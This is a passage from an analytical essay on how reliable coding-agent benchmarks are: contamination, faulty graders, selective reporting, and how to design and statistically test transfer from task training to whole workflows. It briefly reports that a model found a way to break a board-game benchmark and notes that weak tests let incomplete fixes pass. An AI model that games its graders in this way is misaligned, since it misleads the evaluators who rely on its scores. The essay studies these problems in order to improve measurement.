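OpenAI also tested for exposure directly. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second model checked the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had leaked them. All three models could reproduce some fixes or descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of one fix from only the problem's ID number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much the exposure raised their scores. OpenAI reports only that models were more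 likely to solve problems they had seen.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though the group estimates that only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems are faulty. That estimate comes from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* by Brand and Denain (2025), who examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five top systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark even if the 362 problems it didn't audit are all sound. The estimates probably differ because OpenAI audited more problems and because the two groups took different views of how much a programmer should infer from a project's conventions.

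Epoch AI's page also reports that in February 2026 the group upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits, reran key models, and found that the same models scored significantly higher. A chart that combines scores from before and after the upgrade will therefore overstate how much models have improved.

### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which AI agents and human engineers separately reviewed 286 suspicious tasks. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In one task, the instructions show table-of-contents entries that begin with a single space, but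 the hidden tests require two.

Models must pass some of the broken tasks, because the best score was 80.3 per cent and no model could score much above 70 per cent if every broken task were impossible. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. In the agents' review, 4.1 per cent of the benchmark fell in this group, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4 per cent. In other cases a model may guess the hidden requirement or remember it. OpenAI found some signs of exposure on SWE-Bench Pro, but they were much rarer, and no model could recite a whole fix.

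Of the flaws a test can have, checking too little matters most for workflows. An incomplete fix that passes has no consequences in a bank of separate tasks, but in a continuing project the next change builds on it. The agents in *SWE-Residual* did much worse when they started from such work.

Broken tasks distort comparisons between two versions of one model less, such as Froger and colleagues' test of fresh and continuous sessions. A task with impossible requirements fails in both conditions, so it hides a difference instead of creating one. But broken tasks also mean that a score of 80 per cent could already be close to the highest possible score. Dan and colleagues' results support this, because two open models scored close to 100 per cent on repaired tasks.

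Carefully built benchmarks can still have faulty graders. *Every benchmark is broken* describes a programming-contest benchmark whose makers, all olympiad medallists, published tests that let some wrong solutions pass. It also notes that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the maintainers later had to repair nearly a third of the tasks. Models can also find gaps that reviewers miss. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. The same newsletter announces that Epoch AI has begun publishing reviews of benchmark quality.

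### When developers train for the test

Training aimed at a benchmark can raise a model's score even if the model never sees the benchmark's problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said researchers want a new model to do well at its launch, so they take inspiration from the evaluations when they design RL environments. If training also generalises poorly, the model scores well but disappoints at work. His example was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second.

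That example is a workflow failure in miniature. On a task bank, each of the two repairs could count as a success.

Sutskever's argument requires both that training resembles the test and that the resulting skills don't spread easily to other work. If they did spread easily, the resemblance would do little harm. The small gains that Xi and colleagues found outside the training environment support the second claim. The best evidence against it is Mehta and colleagues' finding that practice on long office tasks also improved programming somewhat, which training designed around a coding benchmark can't explain.

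Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, both trains models and publishes a benchmark called FrontierCode, so its results can be used to look for the effect. According to *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), the company first worked out its principles of good software engineering in the benchmark and then applied them in training. If this had fitted the model to the benchmark, FrontierCode scores should have risen more than scores on other benchmarks. The table shows two rounds of Cognition's training, each starting from an open model that already had extensive RL. The figures for the second round come from *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026).

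| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 Code → SWE-1.7 (%) | Kimi K3 → SWE-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1 → 42.3 | 44.2 → 50.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 → 81.5 | 88.3 → 92.8 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5 → 77.8 | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | – | 68.5 → 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | – | 21.5 → 27.3 |

In the first round, the largest gain was 12.2 points, on Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode. But FrontierCode also had the most room for improvement. Training closed 17 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on FrontierCode, 32 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 16 per cent on SWE-Bench Multilingual. In the second round, all four gains were between 4.5 and 5.8 points. So there is little sign in these figures that Cognition raised its FrontierCode score by sacrificing performance on other tests.

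In October 2026, after SWE-2's release, Cognition published version 2.0 of the benchmark, with different and harder tasks. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and by 6.2 on the new one. If that lead had come from fitting to the old tasks, it should have shrunk on the new ones. But Cognition wrote both versions, so a model trained to suit the company's preferences would keep its advantage on both.

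### Choosing the best result

A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes the highest score will overstate it, even with perfect tasks. Suppose that ten checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training, are equally good. Each has an even chance on every one of 100 tasks. Their scores will scatter around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of the ten will be on average

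50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 57.7

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. Nothing about the chosen checkpoint is better, and a new test would put it back at 50. Averaging five attempts at each task reduces the inflation from 7.7 points to about 3.4. Real benchmarks include many tasks that a model nearly always or nearly never solves, so there the noise is smaller. The same thing happens when a developer picks a prompt, a harness or a sampling setting by its score.

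Some of this selection is disclosed. Cognition shows each model at the reasoning effort that scored best, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page does the same but also records the setting and the harness. Company announcements often give much less detail. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first week of September 2026. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubts the ranking based on their published figures, which put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first at agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubts it because the companies gave few details of their harnesses, prompts and sampling.

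### What the tasks leave out

Even a score free of contamination, faulty tests and selection depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers kept. Engineers judged that 39 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced colleague less than 15 minutes, and another 52 per cent between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three problems would take more than four hours. Brand and Denain trace this to how the benchmark was made. Its makers drew the problems from merged code changes that came with tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. A later review removed problems with unclear descriptions, including some that a programmer with more context could have solved.

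Removing unclear problems makes grading fairer but the work less realistic, because engineers often have to find out what a colleague wants before starting. Nearly half of the problems also came from one project, Django, and half dated from 2020 or earlier. In June 2025 Brand and Denain wrote that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models could independently fix small to medium-sized problems in Python projects. That still fairly describes what the benchmark could show when its tests were sound.

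Code that passes the tests may also not be good enough for a project to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed agents' changes that had passed the automated grader, and they would have rejected many of them. The review covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the changes were small, since the human fixes in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines. Maintainers can reject code for reasons that no hidden test covers, such as that it will be hard to change later. In a long project, the agent itself may have to make those later changes.

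FrontierCode tries to grade directly whether a solution is good enough to merge. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and defined what they would merge, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, and a solution that fails one of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total over all the criteria.

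Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a version of the benchmark with larger tasks and less guidance in the prompts. Its reference solutions change 67 per cent more files and 89 per cent more lines than those in version 1.1. The prompts are informal, and the agent has to infer part of the job. For example, if a prompt names a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both. By contrast, the prompt for one task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 lists the cases the hidden tests will cover and the speed-up they require. In 80 per cent of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project actually merged, so a memorised fix is less likely to earn full marks.

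Three models have scores on both the older and the newer versions of the two benchmarks (all in per cent):

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| SWE-2 | 92.8 | 27.3 | 50.0 | 23.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 21.5 | 44.2 | 17.7 |

SWE-2 scored slightly higher than Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Astra solved more than twice as many tasks as SWE-2 on Terminal-Bench 4. Astra also kept 80 per cent of its FrontierCode score on the new version, while Kimi K3 kept 40 per cent. The models whose scores fell more steeply may have been tuned to the old tests. Or the old tests may have been too easy to show real differences in ability, because strong and weaker models all score close to the maximum on an easy test. The scores in the table fit both explanations. Cognition also changed the size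 of the tasks, the prompts and the grading at the same time, so we can't tell which change lowered the scores.

In the newest result, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, the best in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had led Cognition's own list in October with 45.5 per cent. At least 49.1 per cent of Fable 5.2's attempts must have met every blocking criterion, because a solution that fails one gets nothing and no solution gets more than full marks. The share is higher if some of those attempts lost marks elsewhere, so the score does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1 per cent of the model's changes.

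Even FrontierCode 2.0 is a bank of separate tasks. Each task starts from code that the project's maintainers wrote and accepted, and the run ends after one change, so an agent never has to build on its own bad design. SWE-Marathon comes closer to continued work because its tasks involve complete software systems.

### Whole projects that succeeded

Despite these modest scores, agents have completed some very large projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he used Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and Claude translated it in 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read carefully, so software or other agents had to do most of the checking.

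GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line, and estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

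These projects are strong evidence that agents can do more than short tasks. But a rewrite provides much of what a benchmark like FrontierCode 2.0 is designed to leave out. An agent can settle nearly every question about what the new program should do by checking the working original. An engineer can give both versions the same input and compare the results, and a mature project usually has tests as well. The work is also easy to divide, since the old program already consists of files and functions that an agent can translate one at a time.

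Retrying whatever fails a test helps with a five-stage report, but it matters even more in a program rewrite. Suppose a program has 1,000 pieces and an agent translates each correctly 90 per cent of the time. Without any checks, the agent has essentially no chance of getting them all right. If tests catch every error and the agent can try each piece up to six times, the chance that a given piece still fails is 0.1^6, or one in a million, and the whole rewrite succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. If the tests instead miss one error in a hundred, about one error remains in the finished program. These estimates are optimistic because they treat attempts as independent, when an agent that misunderstands a piece once will often misunderstand it again.

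With such checks, an agent that is good at short tasks can complete a very long one, so the rewrites are weaker evidence that it could keep a project coherent without a written specification of the result. Human steering weakens the evidence further, because somebody had to decide that a rewrite was worthwhile, divide the work, notice when an approach was failing and judge when the new version was ready. We can't tell from a supervised success how many of those decisions the agent would have got right alone.

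Some of the work that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has the same advantages. The models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, turning it into a form that a computer can check line by line. Mathematicians had already supplied the proof, and the checking program rejects any invalid step. Other examples had no original to follow. The models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices, which can at least be tested by switching them on.

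A quarterly report falls between the two. The agent can use last quarter's report to see what the new one should look like, but not to check whether this quarter's figures are right. If two offices disagree about a number, the agent can't run a test to find out who is right, so it has to ask someone or find the source.

### What a rise in the score supports

A reader can often set a limit on how much of a rise is spurious. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose by 57 points while about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Even if models went from failing all the broken tasks to passing all of them for bad reasons, about 27 points would remain. Prior exposure to the sound tasks could explain some of those points, but OpenAI found little such exposure, so there is good evidence of real progress. On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose by only 6 points in the last six months. At least 16 per cent of the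 problems were faulty and the models had memorised some of the answers, so that whole gain could be spurious.

Setting such limits requires information that leaderboards rarely include. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail with the results of audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. If SWE-bench Verified had included such a second score from the start, readers could have seen whether the late gains came from the faulty problems.

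A real rise in scores on separate tasks is evidence that each stage of a workflow has become easier for the agent, but the gain on the whole workflow has to be measured directly. If a workflow had five stages, each like a SWE-Bench Pro task and each succeeding independently, a rise from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent per stage would raise success on the whole from less than 0.1 per cent to 33 per cent. Both conditions are doubtful. Motwani and colleagues' models did far worse on chains of dependent tasks than independence would predict, and the stages of office work come with vaguer requests and weaker tests than SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

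Low scores can also mislead. The best model scores below 50% on FrontierCode 2.0, yet an agent had ported Bun months earlier. A safety evaluator who took the low score as a limit on how long agents can work would have missed what they can do when a project has a built-in way to check their work. Such projects include copying an existing program and any harmful task whose success a computer can test.

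## How can the transfer claim be tested?

Suppose a company has trained a model on a bank of office tasks and says the model can now produce quarterly reports. A higher score on reports after training would be weak evidence, because it doesn't show whether training on whole reports would have taught more. A better method is to train several copies of one model on the same material, arranged differently for each copy, and then give them all the same tests.

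Before training, the company should state which of the four kinds of transfer it claims: to new tasks, new environments, longer tasks or joined tasks. For the quarterly report, it claims transfer to joined tasks, in the strong sense that each stage uses the output of the one before. The company should also state the smallest gain that would matter to it, because otherwise it could count almost any result as a success.

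### Training the copies

The starting model should have room to improve at the separate stages and should occasionally complete the whole workflow. The test needs three trained copies:

- **Separate tasks.** Each stage starts from correct files that a task author prepared, and earns its own reward.
- **Joined workflows.** The agent goes through the same stages in order, working from its own earlier output, and the reward depends on the finished report.
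- **Separate tasks after a long history.** Each stage has correct files and its own reward, but starts after a long recorded session.

Without the long-history copy, an advantage for joined workflows could come from practice at dependent work or just from getting used to a long conversation. Froger and colleagues included such a control, and it accounted for nearly all of their improvement on sessions of unrelated tasks.

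All three copies should use the same stages, graders and harness. Matching the computation is harder, because joined runs take longer. Froger and colleagues gave every version the same tasks and let the computation vary. A stricter test would save each copy twice, once after an equal number of tasks and once after equal computation. If the joined copy does better only when it has used more computation, the extra practice may be the reason.

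The researchers should also record how often the joined copy earned any reward in training. If it almost never finished a report, a poor result shows only that the training failed.

### Testing them

All the copies, and the untrained model, should then attempt:

1. isolated tasks that the researchers held back from training
2. longer versions of those tasks, such as reconciling thirty files instead of three
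3. a continuous session of unrelated tasks
4. a dependent workflow that none of the copies has practised, such as preparing a budget

Finally, the researchers should repeat the tests in a different harness, because a model trained in one harness can come to depend on details such as how that harness orders the conversation history (*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, 2026).

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how RL in one harness affects a model's performance in others. They divided a harness into five components, such as the tool interface and context management, and wrote three versions of each, which gives 243 possible harnesses. Training a 4-billion-parameter model in one of these raised its average score on a test of professional tasks by 3.1 points across 18 others. Its score fell by 1.0 point in Claude Code,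 which is built quite differently.

That fall is small and was not typical. Across two model sizes, two RL methods and three benchmarks, training in one harness raised the Claude Code score in 10 of 12 comparisons. In all 12, training in 18 harnesses gave a higher Claude Code score than training in one. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) also found that gains from training in a single harness partly carried over to two unfamiliar ones, where scores rose by 3.3 and 4.6 points. So a change of harness may shrink a gain without removing it. The test also has to include the untrained model in the new harness, because a better harness can raise scores even without training.

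### Keeping outside scores out of training

An outside benchmark no longer tests transfer if researchers use it to choose the reward, the training data or when to stop training. They should make those choices with held-back tasks from the training collection and look at the outside results only at the end. Mehta and colleagues followed this rule, except that they used Toolathlon results early on.

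Another option is to split the outside benchmark. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) divides the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 for the final test. This protects the final score but bases it on fewer tasks, so a benchmark this small is better kept whole. A third party can also hold the test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that tests models on data their developers cannot access.

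### The transfer ratio

A simple measure of how far a gain carries over is

transfer ratio = gain on an outside test / gain on held-back tasks from the training collection

A ratio of 1 means the outside gain was as large as the gain on familiar tasks, and 0 means nothing carried over. Mehta and colleagues' model gained 17.5 points on held-back office tasks. It gained 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 2, so the ratios are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.16.

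These numbers depend on how one measures a gain. A model that starts at 95 per cent can gain at most 5 points, however much it has learned, and a point may be harder to gain on one benchmark than on another. Two other measures account for the starting score. One is the share of previous failures that the model now gets right. The other is the change in log-odds, where the odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate.

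| Outside test | Ratio in points | Ratio in share of failures removed | Ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The benchmarks stay in the same order, but the sizes change a lot. None of the three scales corrects for differences in the kind of difficulty.

A bigger problem is that the 17.5-point gain comes from only 40 tasks. The model solved 4 of them before training and 11 afterwards. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain runs from about 1 to 34 points. The SWE-Bench Pro ratio would be 0.17 if the true gain were 34 points and about 1 if it were 6, so the published ratios describe one experiment only roughly. A test based on this measure would need several hundred held-out tasks.

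### Whole workflows and repeated success

For joined tasks, the researchers can compare the observed success rate with the rate that the separate stages predict:

joining ratio = observed success on the whole workflow / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_h)

Each p is the success rate at one stage when that stage starts from correct files. Multiplying these rates gives the p^h prediction with a separate rate for each stage. The number of stages, h, must be the number the workflow requires, not the number of steps in a particular run.

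A joining ratio well below 1 means the agent is less reliable when it has to connect the stages. For chains of two problems, the ratio is the same as σ_2, the extra reliability that Motwani and colleagues' curriculum improved. An agent that notices and repairs its earlier mistakes could score above 1. The prediction depends on accurate stage rates, since a rate of 80 per cent with a margin of 3 points gives a predicted success rate anywhere from 27 to 39 per cent over five stages.

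The prediction also helps researchers avoid misreading a gain that shrinks as tasks get longer. Suppose training raises reliability per step from 90 to 95 per cent. Success then rises by 5 percentage points on one-step tasks, 25 on ten-step tasks and only 7 on fifty-step tasks. Compounding errors alone are enough to explain the smaller gain at fifty steps.

The researchers should also report how often an agent succeeds in every attempt, because scores can vary widely between runs. On one expense claim in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office workflows in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. In Froger and colleagues' experiment, the average showed only part of the harm from single-task training. The small drop in the average on GAIA2's Execution tasks could have been noise, but after training, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from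 66.3 to 74.7 per cent in fresh sessions and fell from 60.0 to 57.9 per cent in continuous ones. The gap between them therefore grew from about 6 points to 17.

### How large are the error bars?

If two models have success rates p_A and p_B on n tasks, the simplest 95 per cent margin for the difference is

1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n )

The score of Mehta and colleagues' model rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. This gain of 5.8 points has a margin of error of 4.3 points either way, which gives an interval from 1.5 to 10.1 points. That is evidence of a real difference between the two models, though its size is uncertain.

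On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the model's score rose from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent. (The higher score fits 42 successes out of 88 but no whole number out of 89, so one result may be missing.) The margin of error on this 2.8-point gain is about 15 points, giving an interval from −12 to +17, so the result alone cannot show whether the training helped.

The formula treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks. When both models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task cancels out much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. For example, in Froger and colleagues' results for Opus 4.6 on software issues, each score had a margin of about 3.5 points, but the difference between fresh and continuous sessions had a margin of only 0.9 points.

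*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, with one attempt per task, the paired error of the difference between two models' scores is about as large as the error of one model's score. That would narrow the margin to about 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and about 10 on Terminal-Bench 2. Mehta and colleagues say they lack the task-by-task results to calculate proper intervals for all their benchmarks, and they claim no statistical significance.

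Comparing the two models task by task could not rule out chance as the explanation for the Terminal-Bench 2 gain, even in the best case, where the trained model kept all 40 earlier successes and added two. The models would then differ on only two tasks, and chance alone would favour the trained model on both one time in four.

A test of the transfer claim needs repeated runs to detect small improvements. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. They estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

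Running an agent more times on the same tasks gives a better estimate of its accuracy on them, but can't show how it would do on others. NIST's *New Report* calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and recommends stating which one an evaluation measures. A transfer claim is about generalized accuracy, so testing it requires many tasks as well as many runs.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for choosing the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task. With 198 tasks, one attempt per task and typical assumptions, a paired test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points. With ten attempts per task, it can detect a difference of 7.5 points. By the same formula, 200 workflows with five attempts each could detect a difference of about 8 points.

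**Repeating the training.** None of this measures the variation between training runs, where training the same model on the same data with different random seeds produces different models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that three such runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed by up to 7.7 points, which was more than the effect of any change to the data or method that it tested. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations across three runs were between 1 and 3 points, but one was 6.9.

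Suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 2 points. With one run per method, two equally good methods could easily differ by 5.5 points by chance. With three runs per method, that figure falls to about 4.5, allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few runs. On continuous software sessions, Froger and colleagues' method beat single-task training by almost 18 points, which would be very hard to explain by variation between runs.

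A proper test therefore takes a lot of agent time. Three kinds of training, with three training runs each, produce nine models. If each model attempts 200 workflows five times, that makes 9,000 attempts. At half an hour per attempt, the test takes 4,500 hours of agent time and covers only one set of workflows in one harness.

An experiment that finds no gain from transfer may have missed a small one. In Froger and colleagues' experiment, the score on continuous software sessions went from 25.6 to 24.4 per cent after single-task training. Combining the published margins of error gives an interval of about −6 to +4 points for the change, which rules out a large benefit but not one of 2 or 3 points.

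To claim that nothing transferred, researchers should decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole interval around the measured difference lies within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits and also compares a model with itself, so that any difference found in that comparison reveals a fault in the procedure.

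### Tasks that share a session

The formulas so far assume that each task provides independent evidence. In a continuous session, one faulty script can make ten later tasks fail, so those ten failures may count as only one independent observation. Miller found that accounting for groups of related tasks can more than triple the standard error.

If tasks come in groups of size m and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the effective number of tasks is roughly

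n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Froger and colleagues tested 420 software issues in 11 sessions, or about 38 per session. If results within a session had a correlation of even 0.05, the 420 issues would provide only as much information as about 147 independent tasks. Running more sessions therefore improves the estimate more than making each session longer.

Froger and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole sessions instead of single tasks when they calculated their margins of error. That is the right approach, but they had only 11 sessions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulations to show that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow for small tests. With 100 independent tasks, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. Intervals corrected for grouped tasks were also unreliable in small samples.

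For a single success rate, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. If a model solves 4 of 40 tasks, the usual interval runs from 1 to 19 per cent and the Wilson interval from 4 to 23 per cent. For grouped tasks, they recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups.

### What the results would mean

The table assumes that the differences are larger than the error bars.

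| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The separate-task copy improves only on isolated tasks | It learned the stages but not how to work from its own earlier results |
| Its gains disappear in another harness | It learned the habits of the training harness |
| Its gains shrink with length as the stage rates predict | It makes fewer mistakes per step, and the remaining ones still add up |
| Its gains shrink faster than the stage rates predict | Long histories or links between stages cause additional failures |
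| The long-history copy does as well as the joined copy on every test | The model needed practice with long histories, not with dependent stages |
| The joined copy leads only on dependent workflows | Practice on whole workflows taught it to connect stages |
| The separate-task copy improves on every test, in both harnesses, and keeps up with the joined copy | The transfer claim holds for this model and this kind of work |
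| The joined copy improves on nothing | Its rewards were probably too rare, so the comparison is uninformative |

Real results will often be mixed. The separate-task copy might improve on the unseen workflow by 6 points and the joined copy by 15. Training on separate tasks would then have helped with whole workflows, but less than half as much as the joined training. Whether the joined training is worth its extra cost depends on how large that cost is and how much damage a failed report does.
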